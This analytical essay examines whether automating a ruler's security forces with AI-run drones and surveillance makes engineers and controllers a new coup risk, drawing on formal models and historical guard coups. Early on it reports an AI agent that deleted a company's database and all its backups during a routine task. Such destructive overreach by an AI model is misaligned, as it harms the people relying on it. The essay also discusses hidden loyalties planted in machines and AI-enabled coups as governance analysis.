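In 2008 Terry Childs, a network engineer for the city of San Francisco, refused to give his superiors the passwords to a network that carried much of the city government's data. He held out for 12 days, partly from a jail cell, before giving them to the mayor. The network kept running, but nobody else could administer it. A ruler locked out of an automated force in the same way might be overthrown within hours if there were a crowd outside the palace. Childs could withhold access because he alone had it, so a ruler could reduce this danger by giving a second person the same access, though that person could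 also misuse it.

People with enough access to do routine work often have enough to do great damage. An article by Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier, listed in Schneier's *Essays* (2026), describes an AI agent that ran into a problem during a routine task at a company in April 2026 and, while trying to complete the task, deleted the company's database and all its backups. A person with the same permissions and a grudge could have done the same damage on purpose.

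Software engineers can reach more of the force than operators can, and they can prepare a betrayal long before it takes effect. Davis Lu, a developer at the manufacturer Eaton in Ohio, planted code that would lock out other users if the company disabled his account. According to US prosecutors, the code ran when Eaton put him on leave in 2019 and affected thousands of employees worldwide. A jury convicted him in 2025. A ruler who removes a disloyal engineer could set off similar damage, and the engineer's replacement would have to find out what else was left behind.

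An engineer who wanted to turn the machines, rather than just make them fail, would have to get them to accept new orders or give them a hidden loyalty from the start. The machines would also have to pass the ruler's tests in the meantime. But a single change might affect many kinds of machine. Forethought's researchers warn that if AI systems from one developer design most of a military's equipment, those systems may reuse the same software throughout, so a few flaws could compromise most of the equipment.

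### People who control what the ruler sees

The staff who run sensors and data are best placed to blind the ruler. Gunitsky uses the example of Yevgeny Prigozhin, head of the Wagner mercenary company, who sent his troops towards Moscow in June 2023. Vladimir Putin depended on his security services to tell him what was happening. Future rulers may instead receive warnings from software that sorts intercepted messages, camera feeds and regional reports. Gunitsky and Schneier imagine the engineers who run this software making a deal with a challenger. The engineers could delay alerts by a few hours, or make a recognition system fail at the right moment.

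Engineers could not have hidden Wagner's 2023 march on Moscow by blinding an automated force, because Prigozhin announced his rebellion online, residents filmed the column as it passed, and the ruler could have learned of it by telephone. Hiding it for even a few hours would have mattered, since the column covered most of the distance in a day. Blinding would work better during the preparations, when the signs of a plot are a few unusual meetings or payments and the ruler has no other way to notice them. It would also work better against a ruler who had dismissed the informants and local police chiefs who used to report separately.

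False information does more harm when machines act on it quickly. Fink and Westlake warn that autonomy can speed up the consequences of unreliable intelligence, and that there may be little chance to correct a mistake once drones enter contested airspace and communications begin to fail. They are discussing honest errors, but deliberate falsification would have the same effect.

Nagawa (2026) argues in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that autocrats with AI surveillance will root out officials who slow down their work, leak information or refuse to cooperate. Such surveillance could make betrayal by operators and clerks much easier to detect. It would do less against the people who run the surveillance system, because they would be providing the evidence about themselves.

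The people under surveillance can also resist together. Gunitsky describes a Chinese system called Zero Trust, which compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments found the system hard to tolerate and, under pressure from the officials it monitored, began to roll it back in 2019. This was open withholding that required no sabotage, and it resembles mass defection more than a plot by technicians because it took many officials with a shared grievance.

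### Networks, power and suppliers

Communications and power staff can stop an automated force without understanding how it works, by disconnecting its cameras or cutting power to its servers. They can rarely turn it against the ruler, because transmitting orders doesn't enable them to write ones the machines will accept. Many have civilian counterparts at telephone and electricity companies, which makes them easier to replace than the engineers who know one particular system.

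Making the machines more autonomous would reduce the power of communications staff. Engineers at China Electronics Technology Group Corporation claim that their drones can complete a mission together "even with zero signal", according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute. If so, a disloyal technician could not stop the drones by cutting the link, and a loyal one could not recall them after a disloyal commander had sent them out. The drones would still have to recharge, so whoever controlled the charging stations could eventually withhold them, though perhaps too late to affect a coup that lasts only a few hours.

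Outside suppliers can hold several of these positions at once. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System in a recent military operation, so the officers relied on two companies for access to the model. According to The Insider, the Iranian mobile operator Ariantel received Russian technology to help build a counterpart to SORM, the system Russia's security service uses to record calls, messages and browsing. Engineers who helped design a system may know its weaknesses better than the government that uses it.

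Even the operators may be in another country. Axios reports that Waymo was the only one of the seven driverless-vehicle companies to use remote staff overseas. A ruler could not easily vet or arrest such staff, but a foreign government might be able to do both. A supplier can also withdraw its service openly, as happened in June 2026. A ruler who has built a whole police force around one system may need years to replace it.

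A supplier's former employee can also be a danger. In 2000, Vitek Boden, who had worked for the company that installed the sewage controls in Maroochy Shire, Australia, repeatedly interfered with the pumping stations by radio after the local council turned him down for a job. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage flowed into parks and rivers. The operators at first suspected faults in a new system, and the police caught Boden in April, after weeks of trouble. This is a small case of turning because Boden sent the pumps commands that harmed their owner, rather than only switching them off.

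### What engineers can do without troops

None of these cases looks much like a coup. Childs, Lu and Boden each acted alone over a personal grievance and were sentenced to prison, and their employers recovered. However, undetected sabotage does not end up in court, so the well-known cases probably make insiders look less successful than they are. Three cases from city services and business also reveal little about how engineers would behave if they could help to overthrow a dictator. They do show that one technician can withhold or damage an important system for days or weeks, sometimes before anyone realises that it is deliberate.

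Ruling requires the cooperation of generals, judges and tax officials, who would have no reason to obey an engineer. Colonels who seize power have a rank that other officers recognise and units that already take their orders. Most engineers have neither. Gunitsky and Schneier's comparison with the Praetorian Guard therefore fits engineers only in part, because the Praetorians were armed and could kill an emperor as well as abandon him.

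Engineers could still bring a ruler down by helping someone else. If they stopped the machines while a crowd was approaching the palace, they would help the crowd as the Romanian army did in 1989 when it refused to keep using force. That took refusal across an army, but in an automated force a few people at the right control point might have the same effect as a mass defection.

An engineer is even more useful to a general planning a coup. The general may have loyal troops but worry that the ruler will see them moving, or that the ruler's machines will stop them at the city limits. The engineer can deal with both problems without troops. With such help, a force as small as the ones that succeeded in Gabon, Dahomey and Ghana might be enough even in a heavily automated state.

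But the partnership is risky for both the general and the engineer. The general has to reveal the plot to someone who might report it, and well-paid, closely watched engineers have good reasons to do so. The engineer has to trust the general to keep promises after the coup, when the general has the soldiers and no court will enforce the deal. The engineer's best protection is that the new ruler will also need someone to run the machines, but a general who can quickly find another engineer has little reason to keep those promises.

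Engineers may also get much of what they want without betraying anyone. A ruler who knows that only a few people can keep the system running may give them money, privileges and a say in policy. Gunitsky and Schneier describe this dependence as a form of power in itself, and using that power is much safer for an engineer than joining a coup.

Technicians would be more dangerous on their own if the machines could seize buildings, guard prisoners and fight off troops loyal to the ruler without human help. An engineer who controlled such machines would no longer need a general for the fighting, although someone would still have to persuade the rest of the state to accept the result. If the force is only partly automated, the most dangerous combination is a commander whom some troops will follow and an engineer who can keep everyone else's machines out of the fight. Torges suggests safeguards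 modelled on those for nuclear weapons, including limits on how much of a force any one node can reach.

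## When would automation leave the ruler safer?

Automation leaves a ruler safer if it lowers the risk of mass defection by more than it raises the risk of an insider coup. Nobody has measured either effect for an automated force, but political scientists' mathematical models of rulers and their armed protectors help identify what the answer depends on.

### A worked example

Let m be the chance that mass defection brings the ruler down in a given year, and let s be the chance that insiders do. If the two dangers are independent, the ruler survives the year with probability (1 − m)(1 − s), so the total risk is 1 − (1 − m)(1 − s). The table uses invented values of m and s for three levels of automation.

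| Automated share of the force | m | s | Total risk per year | Chance of surviving ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 3% | 8.8% | 40% |
| Half | 3% | 5% | 7.9% | 44% |
| Nine-tenths | 0.5% | 9% | 9.5% | 37% |

This ruler is safest with half the force automated. Reaching that level lowers the risk from mass defection by three percentage points and raises the risk from insiders by two. Automating nine-tenths of the force lowers the risk from mass defection by another 2.5 points but raises the risk from insiders by another four.

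Total risk is lowest in the middle because of the assumption that s rises at an increasing rate. For each tenth of the force that the ruler automates, m falls by a nearly constant 0.6 points or so, while s rises by 0.4 points up to the halfway mark and by a full point after it. If s kept rising at the slower rate, it would reach 6.6 percent at nine-tenths. Total risk there would be 7.1 percent, and the ruler would be safer automating past the halfway mark. If s instead rose in a straight line from 3 to 9 percent, it would already be 6.3 percent at the halfway mark. Total risk there would be 9.1 percent, and the ruler would be safest with no machines at all. A ruler who knew the risks at both ends but not the path between them could not tell whether to automate half the force or none of it.

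Two things should make s accelerate as automation increases. First, each person's average share of the force grows at an increasing rate. If staff numbers fall in line with automation, this share doubles between zero and 50 percent automation, and also doubles between just 80 and 90 percent. Second, the human units that could resist a plot shrink. An engineer who can reach every machine in a half-automated force still faces an equally large human half, but at 90 percent automation the same engineer faces only a tenth of the force. The danger might therefore stay low for a long time and then jump once the machines can defeat everyone else.

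The assumption that the two dangers are independent matters less for the shape of the result. An economic crisis could anger the police and the engineers in the same year. In the extreme case, the smaller danger occurs only in years when the larger one does, and the total risk equals the larger of m and s. That gives 6, 5 and 9 percent, so the middle level of automation is still the safest. However, protests seem to trigger some coups, so a ruler who prevents crowds from forming may also prevent some coups. In that case s would rise less than the table assumes, and more automation would make the ruler safer.

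### The army as a last resort

Three models help explain what determines m and s. None includes machines, so the applications to automated forces below are extensions of the models and not among their results.

In most dictatorships, the police and internal security agencies handle everyday repression, but they lack the personnel, equipment and training to put down an uprising of several tens of thousands of people. The ruler needs the army for that and so faces the guardianship dilemma, as Svolik argues in *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators* (2012).

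Svolik (2013), in *Contracting on Violence*, modeled this dilemma. A government facing a threat from people excluded from power must decide how much to give the army without knowing exactly how large the threat is. An army with resources r defeats a threat of size t with probability r/(r + t), so an army as strong as the threat wins half the time, and one three times as strong wins three-quarters of the time. More resources also make a coup more likely to succeed. The army and the government agree on a policy compromise, which the government is tempted to break. The army cannot be sure whether the government has broken it, so it may have to decide whether to intervene based only on suspicion, and a failed coup can end in prison or execution.

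Svolik finds that the army is most likely to intervene when the mass threat is of intermediate size. If the threat is small, the government can keep the army too weak for a coup. If it is very large, the army is so strong that the government gives in to its demands, and the army has no need to intervene. In between, the army is strong enough to make a coup plausible but not certain to succeed, so the government is willing to risk refusing its demands.

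Svolik's essay gives examples of all three situations. Tunisia's president Zine El Abidine Ben Ali kept the army small, poorly equipped and out of politics, as his predecessor had. This protected him from the army but not from protesters. When they overwhelmed the police, the army chief of staff, Rachid Ammar, defied orders to intervene, and Ben Ali fled in January 2011. In 1930s Cuba, at the other extreme, the army had become indispensable for keeping order. When President Miguel Mariano Gómez vetoed a bill in 1936 that would have expanded the army's role in rural schools, its chief, Fulgencio Batista, had Congress impeach him. Pakistan under Nawaz Sharif, an elected prime minister, was in between. Sharif forced out one army chief in 1998, when he was popular, but when he tried to dismiss the next in 1999, after his popularity had waned, the army deposed him.

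Svolik tested the model with data on 738 authoritarian leaders between 1946 and 2002, using economic inequality as a proxy for the size of the mass threat. As inequality rose, military intervention became more likely at first and then less likely, as the model implies. But inequality is a rough measure of the threat, because the poor in a very unequal country may be too badly organised to threaten anyone.

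Machines that could use force might let a ruler stop a large crowd without a strong army, which Ben Ali could not do. But the ruler would then have to give the machines' controllers the resources he had denied his generals. If the controllers became as indispensable as the Cuban army, they could make similar demands.

Surveillance works differently in this model because it reduces the threat itself. This clearly benefits a ruler like Ben Ali, who already has a weak army. A ruler in the Cuban position might at first be worse off. The ruler would need the army less and could start to refuse its demands, while the army would still have the strength it built up earlier. This is the intermediate situation, in which coups are most likely. The danger would pass only if the threat kept shrinking and the ruler managed to shrink the army with it.

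In the worked example, s could then rise and fall again instead of rising faster and faster. If s were 2 percent at nine-tenths automation instead of 9 percent, the total risk there would be only 2.5 percent, and the minimum in the middle would disappear. Svolik's model therefore doesn't support stopping halfway as a general rule.

### What a plotter inherits

Those who seize power in a coup inherit the danger the old ruler faced. After soldiers overthrew Mali's president, Amadou Toumani Touré, in March 2012, the state still had to fight the Tuareg rebellion. In *The Guardianship Dilemma*, McMahon and Slantchev (2015) built a model around this point and concluded that a serious threat can make a general more loyal.

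In their model, a ruler chooses a general and decides how many resources to provide. The general then stays loyal or attempts a coup. Afterwards, whoever is in charge of the army has to defeat a threat of size T, which can be foreign or domestic. Ruling is worth 1 to the general, and serving the ruler is worth b, which is less than 1. Losing to the ruler or the threat is worth nothing, and attempting a coup costs c. Let x be the general's strength, meaning competence multiplied by resources, and let the ruler's own defences have a strength of 1. A coup succeeds with probability x/(x + 1), and the general defeats the threat with probability x/(x + T). The general's expected payoffs are therefore:

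- from staying loyal: b × x/(x + T)
- from a coup: x/(x + 1) × x/(x + T) − c

Suppose that b is 0.25 and c is 0.3, the values McMahon and Slantchev use in their illustrations, and that the general has a strength of 4. Against a threat of size 4, loyalty is worth 0.125 to the general and a coup 0.10, so the general stays loyal. Against a threat of size 1, loyalty is worth 0.20 and a coup 0.34, so the general attempts one. The coup is worth more against the smaller threat because the general is much more likely to survive to enjoy power. A stronger general needs a larger threat to stay loyal. The threat must be at least 3.3 for a general with a strength of 4, and at least 10.5 for one with a strength of 9.

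Automation could upset this balance by making crowds less dangerous. If a surveillance system reduced the threat from 4 to 1, the loyal general in the example would plot a coup. McMahon and Slantchev show that a ruler who knows the size of the threat can always prevent this by giving the general fewer resources, choosing one from a more privileged group (which raises b) or making coups more damaging for the general. So the ruler can still end up safer, but has to cut the general's strength as the threat falls.

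The ruler could also use machines to strengthen the palace's defences. If their strength rose from 1 to 3 in the example, the value of a coup against the smaller threat would fall from 0.34 to 0.16, below the 0.20 value of staying loyal. If their strength only doubled, a coup would still be worth more than loyalty. But these defences help only if the general cannot control or disable them. If the two forces share a software supplier or network, a plotter could gain access to both.

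According to McMahon and Slantchev, coups occur when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does. A ruler who thinks the threat is probably small keeps the army weak and loyal, and is poorly defended if the threat turns out to be large. A ruler who thinks it is probably large strengthens the army, and the general uses that strength for a coup if the threat turns out to be small. This dilemma weakens as the ruler's estimate gets closer to the general's.

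Surveillance could bring the two estimates closer together, since a ruler who can see the streets depends less on the generals' reports. It could also move them further apart if the ruler sees only a score or a map that the engineers produce, because the system's controllers could then exaggerate the danger as well as hide it. Controllers who reported growing unrest could obtain more machines and wider access while knowing that the streets were calm enough for a coup to be worth attempting.

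McMahon and Slantchev also reject part of the usual trade-off between loyalty and competence. They argue that a ruler pays for resources but not for competence, so it is better to hire the most capable general and provide fewer resources than to hire a loyal but incompetent one who wastes them. For an automated force, this would mean hiring the best engineers and limiting their access. That should work for an engineer who maintains one type of drone. It works less well for the engineer who designed the access controls, because that person has the skill to get around them.

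McMahon and Slantchev's model may understate the danger of automation in one respect. They assume that a stronger army always has a better chance of success in a coup, but they acknowledge that a very large and complex army may be harder to organise for a plot. This could explain why the armies of the Soviet Union, North Korea and China have stayed out of politics. They treat such cases as exceptional because few countries have enough people for an army that large. Any protection that size offers the ruler comes from the number of people who would have to cooperate in a coup or stand aside, and an automated force could be as strong as a large army without offering that protection.

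### Guards who would outlast the ruler

Neither model lets soldiers simply refuse to fight. In *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (2022), the political scientist Jack Paine lets the military be disloyal either by staging a coup or by declining to defend the ruler against an uprising.

Paine assumes that soldiers consider what would happen to them under the next government. A competent, professional army can often expect to survive a change of regime, so it has little reason to fight hard for the current ruler. An army with personal or ethnic ties to the ruler would probably fall with the regime, so it has more reason to fight, even if it is less capable. Paine concludes that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies may let them fall, and less because of coups. A competent army is the better choice only when the opposition is strong and would destroy the army if it won,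 because only that threat will make a professional army fight for its own survival.

Svolik's examples from the Arab Spring fit this reasoning. Tunisia's army had few privileges to lose and stood aside. In Syria, the regime had long favored Alawis, the ruling family's religious minority, for key security posts. Alawi officers could expect to fall with the regime, and the army fought to defend it.

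Most engineers are closer to the Tunisian position. A new government would still need telephone networks, databases and traffic cameras, and might want to keep the drones too, so engineers could let the ruler fall and keep their jobs. By Paine's reasoning, a ruler should therefore worry more about engineers withholding the force during an uprising than about them turning it against him. A ruler who replaces a militia of relatives with well-trained technicians may lose the people who had the most reason to fight for him.

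The ruler could try to give engineers a stake in the regime's survival by involving them in its crimes. Engineers who have compiled arrest lists or directed armed drones at protesters may expect a democratic government to put them on trial, which gives them a reason to resist a popular uprising. This fear protects the ruler much less against a coup by a general, who could offer the engineers immunity and may have been involved in the same crimes.

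### How replaceable the guards are

Roff used selectorate theory to argue that autonomous weapons would free rulers from paying their enforcers, but the theory also gives a reason to expect the opposite. Let W be the size of the winning coalition and S the size of the selectorate from which its members come. Members are most loyal when W/S is small, because a new ruler could choose from many other people and would probably not need them.

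Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016), in *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics*, present a simple version. The government has revenue R, and the ruler depends on a coalition of W people drawn from a pool of S. A challenger tries to win over at least one member of that coalition and can promise each supporter at most R/W. But once in power, the challenger will choose a new coalition from the whole pool, so a defector has only a W/S chance of a place in it, and the promise is worth W/S × R/W = R/S. A ruler who pays each supporter R/S is safe from defections, spends W/S of the revenue on loyalty and keeps the rest.

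Suppose a ruler with revenue of $100 million depends on 1,000 soldiers from a pool of 100,000. After automation, the ruler depends on 20 experts. The table gives the results for two pools of qualified experts. The numbers are again invented.

| | Soldiers | Scarce experts | Experts with many possible replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| People the ruler needs (W) | 1,000 | 20 | 20 |
| Pool of candidates (S) | 100,000 | 100 | 2,000 |
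| W/S | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Challenger's best offer per person | $100,000 | $5 million | $5 million |
| Pay that keeps each person loyal | $1,000 | $1 million | $50,000 |
| Ruler's total bill | $1 million | $20 million | $1 million |

With only 100 qualified people in the country, the ruler needs one-fiftieth as many supporters but pays twenty times as much in total for their loyalty. Scarce experts can therefore be less loyal than replaceable soldiers at the same pay. The total bill depends on the ratio of supporters needed to qualified people (W/S), not on the number of supporters alone. With 2,000 qualified people, the bill is the same as for soldiers, and with more than 2,000, automation makes loyalty cheaper.

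The model may still understate what engineers can demand. It gives everyone in the pool an equal chance of a place under the challenger, but a new ruler would especially want people who already knew the system. If each of the 20 experts had a 50 percent chance of keeping the job, the challenger's offer of $5 million would be worth $2.5 million, and the ruler would have to spend half the revenue to match it. The model also overstates the danger from 1,000 soldiers because it assumes a single defector can bring down the ruler, which is reasonable for an engineer who holds a control point but strange for a private. Both problems suggest that the difference between soldiers and experts is larger than the table shows.

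A ruler can change these numbers. Smith (2023) tests an extended version of the theory in which governments change their institutions according to how likely leaders think a revolt or coup is. A ruler with an automated force could enlarge the pool by training more engineers, buying standard equipment that many people can operate and requiring good documentation. But this takes years, and the ruler would be vulnerable in the meantime.

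The ruler's advantage also depends on treating insiders well. The standard theory assumes that members of the ruler's coalition are certain to keep their places, while a challenger's supporters might not keep theirs. Zeilberger (2024), in *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited*, points out that this poorly describes rulers such as Stalin and Saddam Hussein, who purged their own supporters. If insiders are as unsure of their future under the ruler as under a challenger, the ruler must match the challenger's best offer. In a numerical example with a coalition of 300 and a selectorate of 10,000, a ruler with secure insiders has about 20,780 units of revenue left to spend freely, while one whose insiders are equally unsure about both leaders has none.

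Purging engineers can therefore increase what the ruler must pay to keep the rest loyal, even if everyone removed really was disloyal. Just training replacements could have a similar effect. A larger pool of engineers reduces what the current staff can expect from a challenger, but it also makes them wonder how long the ruler will keep them. To avoid that worry, the ruler has to convince them that the newcomers are there for emergencies.

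### The advantages of a small group

A ruler with fewer people to pay can pay each of them much more. Suppose 10,000 riot police each earn $5,000 a year, for a total of $50 million. If 100 controllers replace them, the same budget could pay each controller $500,000 a year, which may be far more than they could earn elsewhere. The ruler could also watch 100 people far more closely than 10,000.

Whether $500,000 is enough depends on what a plot would offer. Suppose a challenger promises each controller $10 million a year after a coup. If the controllers see a 20 percent chance that the coup will succeed and the challenger will keep the promise, the offer is worth $2 million a year to each of them. Matching it for all 100 would cost $200 million, four times the old police budget. If surveillance of the controllers reduces that chance to 5 percent, the offer is worth $500,000, and the old budget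 is just enough. The threat of prison would reduce the necessary salary further. Surveillance can therefore replace much of the pay, provided that the ruler has someone other than the controllers to carry it out.

Not every controller needs such a salary. If only ten of the 100 occupy control points, the ruler could pay those ten $2 million each, for a total of $20 million, and treat the others as ordinary employees. But the ruler has to know where the control points are. Otherwise, the ruler might underpay a technician who seems unimportant but is dangerous because they hold the only copy of a password.

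A ruler's promises are more credible to people the ruler cannot do without. Gehlbach and colleagues describe a model by the economist Roger Myerson in which a ruler needs help from two notables and may cheat one of them out of a promised wage. The temptation to cheat depends on how well the ruler could manage with the other notable alone. Suppose that staying in power is worth 100 to the ruler, each wage costs 10, and the ruler is certain to survive with both notables' help. If one notable's help gives the ruler a 95 percent chance of survival, cheating the other saves 10 for an expected loss of 5. If it gives only a 50 percent chance, the expected loss is 50, and the ruler will pay both. An engineer whom the ruler cannot do without can therefore trust a promise of future pay more than a soldier whom the ruler could do without. This makes the engineer's loyalty easier to buy, although the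 engineer can demand higher pay.

Finally, a small group of plotters may not trust one another. In a model by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, which Gehlbach and colleagues also present, each member of an elite has a certain amount of power. Any group can eliminate the others if it has more power than they do, but the survivors may then turn on each other. Suppose the ruler has a power of 10 and faces three controllers with powers of 3, 4 and 5. Together the controllers have 12, so they can remove the ruler. They need not fear each other afterwards, because if two of them eliminated the third, the stronger of the two would then eliminate the weaker, so the weaker has no reason to take part. This resembles the fall of Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's security chief, whose colleagues removed him in 1953 although he was probably the most powerful of them.

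Now suppose there are only two controllers, with powers of 5 and 6. Together they also outweigh the ruler, but the weaker one should refuse to join a plot because the stronger one could take everything afterwards. In this model, the ruler is safer with two powerful controllers than with three weaker ones. If only secrecy mattered, two would be more dangerous, since a plot between two people is less likely to leak. The ruler would lose this protection if one controller could command more power than everyone else combined, because that person would not need a partner. An engineer with access to every machine might be in that position.

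## What has happened to rulers who relied on a small guard?

No ruler has yet lost power to the controllers of an automated force, so the closest evidence comes from palace guards. A guard is much smaller than the army, but it is armed and already inside the palace, and for a few hours it may be the only force that can affect the outcome.

### The guards of Rome and Istanbul

Rome's legions served in the provinces, often weeks from the capital, so the several thousand soldiers of the Praetorian Guard were the strongest force in the city. In AD 23 their commander, Sejanus, moved them into a single walled camp on the city's edge, which made it easier for them to act together.

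In AD 68, several provinces were in revolt, but Nero still had the Praetorian Guard. According to Plutarch, one of its two commanders, Nymphidius Sabinus, told the soldiers that Nero had already fled. He promised each of them 30,000 sesterces, about ten years' pay, for supporting Galba, a rebel governor in Spain. The Guard deserted Nero, who killed himself. Nymphidius tried to become emperor, and his own soldiers killed him. Galba refused to pay the bonus, and early in 69 the Guard killed him too.

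In 193, guardsmen killed the emperor Pertinax, whose reforms they resented, less than three months into his reign. The Guard then auctioned the throne at its camp, and a senator named Didius Julianus won with an offer of 25,000 sesterces per man. Septimius Severus marched on Rome with legions from the Danube. The Guard could not protect Julianus from this much larger army, and the Senate had him executed after nine weeks as emperor. Severus dismissed the entire Guard and replaced its members with his own legionaries.

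The Janissaries, the household infantry of the Ottoman sultans, often used their position to protect their jobs. In 1622 they deposed Osman II, who was rumoured to be planning a new army to replace them, and his captors strangled him. In 1807 they helped overthrow Selim III, who had begun to train such an army along European lines. Mahmud II spent almost two decades preparing to move against them. He won over the artillery and the religious scholars and promoted loyal officers within the corps before he announced a new infantry force in June 1826. When the Janissaries rebelled, his gunners shelled their barracks and killed thousands, and he abolished the corps.

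By then the Janissaries were no longer a small guard. Their payroll listed more than 100,000 names, many of them traders who never fought. But they are a useful precedent for a ruler who wants to depend less on a few engineers. Osman and Selim both fell before the Janissaries' replacements were ready, and engineers whose replacements are being trained have the same reason to act early.

### Niger and Gabon in 2023

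In March 2021, two days before Mohamed Bazoum became president of Niger, the presidential guard beat back soldiers who attacked the palace. On 26 July 2023 the same guard, under the same commander, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, detained Bazoum in his residence. Bazoum had reportedly been planning to replace Tchiani.

The army could have crushed the guard, but the guard won without a battle because it held the president, and an attack to rescue him would have put him at risk. On the first day, the presidency announced that the army and the national guard were ready to attack if the mutineers did not back down. The next day, the army's high command endorsed the takeover, saying it wanted to avoid deadly fighting between the forces and keep the president and his family safe.

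Gabon's Republican Guard was better equipped than the regular army, and its commander, General Brice Oligui Nguema, was a cousin of the president, Ali Bongo. On 30 August 2023, minutes after officials declared that Bongo had won a third term, officers from several branches of the security forces annulled the election on television. The guard confined Bongo to his residence, and crowds celebrated in the streets. Nguema became transitional president, and in April 2025 he won a presidential election with more than 90 percent of the vote.

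Bongo had followed the standard advice to put a relative in charge of the guard. Family ties gave Nguema a reason to defend the regime against outsiders, but much less reason to defend Bongo himself. A member of the ruling family could take over and leave much of the old elite in place.

### A guard that stayed loyal

Early on 11 November 1960, rebel officers surrounded the palace of South Vietnam's president, Ngo Dinh Diem. They had also seized broadcasting stations and the army headquarters and closed the airport. The presidential guard, which had been warned, barricaded the compound and drove the attackers back with gunfire. This gave Diem time to call for help from two infantry divisions outside Saigon. The rebels surrendered after the divisions arrived.

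A loyal guard can hold off attackers for a few hours, but it needs other troops to come to its aid. When the guard fought for Diem again in November 1963, the generals behind the coup had made sure that none would. The Fifth Division, which had helped to rescue him in 1960, took part in the attack. Diem slipped out of the palace, and officers killed him the next day.

By 1975, Bangladesh's president, Sheikh Mujibur Rahman, had built up a militia of about 30,000 to balance the army, but he had no separate guard at his house. Two army battalions attacked before dawn that year, killed him there and surrounded the militia's stations before it could deploy.

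### Why betrayals are easier to remember

The famous cases make guards look more treacherous than they are. Diem's escape in 1960 is much less famous than the auction of 193, and most of what loyal guards do leaves even less of a trace. If officers abandon a plot because they do not think they can get past the guard, there is no coup for historians to write about.

Statistics on coup attempts correct part of this bias. In data on 387 attempts between 1950 and 2017, plotters had about an 84 percent chance of success if they captured the leader and about a 25 percent chance if they did not. They captured the leader in an estimated 56 percent of attempts where there was no presidential guard independent of the army, and in 28 percent where there was one. Together, these estimates imply that a coup attempt has roughly a 58 percent chance of success against a ruler without such a guard and a 42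 percent chance against a ruler with one.

However, the comparison of capture rates leaves out every attempt that the guard itself joined, so it measures only the value of a loyal guard. Suppose that coups involving the guard succeed 84 percent of the time, since the guard can easily capture the leader. If attempts were equally common with and without a guard, the guard would have to join about 38 percent of them before it did the ruler more harm than good. The threshold is higher if guards discourage other plotters. If a guard deterred everyone else, it would be behind every remaining attempt, but the ruler could still be safer than without a guard.

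For an automated force, the equivalent ratio is the number of outside plots the machines stop for each plot their controllers start. Nobody knows this ratio, but the figures for guards suggest that a ruler could tolerate a fair amount of disloyalty among controllers if the machines protected the palace well.

### Making a coup look finished

Tchiani and Nguema succeeded because other armed units accepted what they had done. The political scientist Naunihal Singh made this kind of acceptance central to his book *Seizing Power* (2014), in which he argued that coups are coordination games. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* quotes his definition of these as situations in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing". Singh rejected two common views of coups, as battles won by the stronger side and as elections won by the more popular side.

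Officers' opinions may matter little in such a game. Suppose a colonel values being on the winning side at 10 and being on the losing side at 0. He prefers the president, so siding with the president is worth an extra 2 whether or not the coup succeeds. If the coup has a probability p of success, joining it is worth 10p and opposing it is worth 10(1 − p) + 2, so he will join once p exceeds 60 percent. Even if the extra value were 5, he would join once p exceeded 75 percent. Because p depends on what the other colonels do, plotters may be able to win by convincing everyone that they are winning.

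Plotters therefore seize radio stations and announce that the whole army is behind them. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, of Forethought, describes another tactic from Singh's book, in which plotters call the top commanders to a meeting and declare that everyone there has agreed to the coup. Each commander sees that nobody objects and concludes that the others support it. Nymphidius did something similar when he told the Praetorians that Nero was already gone.

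Singh collected data on coup attempts around the world from 1950 to 2000. He counted any explicit action by part of the military, police or security forces meant to overthrow the government. *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* (Anderson, 2016) reports that an attempt counted as a success if it displaced the government for at least a week and the new government was substantively different. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) gives his totals as 471 attempts and 238 successes. Singh also spent hundreds of hours interviewing people about seven attempts in Ghana.

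Coups succeeded more often when the plotters held higher rank. Hale (2018) reports in *The Turkish Military in Politics, and the Attempted Coup of 15-16 July* that almost 70 percent of coups from the top of the military, usually by generals, succeeded. The rate was just over 40 percent for majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels, and under 30 percent for captains and everyone below them. If coups were decided like battles, majors and colonels should do better than generals, because they command the fighting units. Singh argues that generals can more easily make a coup look settled. They can call meetings and issue orders through the normal chain of command, and other officers believe them when they claim to have support.

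In Gabon, two officers of the Republican Guard led coup attempts against Bongo, and only the guard's general succeeded. In January 2019, while Bongo was abroad recovering from a stroke, a lieutenant and a few soldiers took over the state radio station and called for an uprising. Security forces retook the station within hours. The general's coup came four years later. The attempts differed in more than their leaders' ranks, since in 2019 Bongo was out of the country and could not be captured, and there was no disputed election to annul.

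### How well the theory holds up

Singh's best evidence that expectations can outweigh military strength comes from Moscow in August 1991, when senior Soviet officials and generals tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. They had far more troops than Boris Yeltsin, who led the resistance from the Russian parliament building. But Yeltsin's side convinced the public and the army that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers, according to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017). The plotters came to doubt that their own troops would obey and called off the attack on the parliament.

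Orbach accepts Singh's theory in general but thinks Singh gives too little weight to ideology. In July 1944, German officers told their colleagues that the whole army had joined their coup against Hitler. Nobody believed them once it was clear Hitler had survived, because everyone assumed soldiers would not follow anyone else while he was alive. Orbach also points out that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and that plotters can no longer silence the other side. Plotters in Turkey occupied a major television station in 2016, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan addressed the country through a mobile phone and crowds surrounded the tanks.

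In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz makes a similar objection to one of the Ghanaian cases. By Singh's own account, a 1967 coup failed when loyal mid-level officers confronted and arrested the plotters, yet he presents it as a near success for plotters who controlled the message. Evidently, a few people who are not swayed by the broadcast can be enough to stop a coup.

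These objections make broadcasts less important, but Hitler's survival and Erdoğan's call still changed what officers expected other officers to do.

### When the other units are machines

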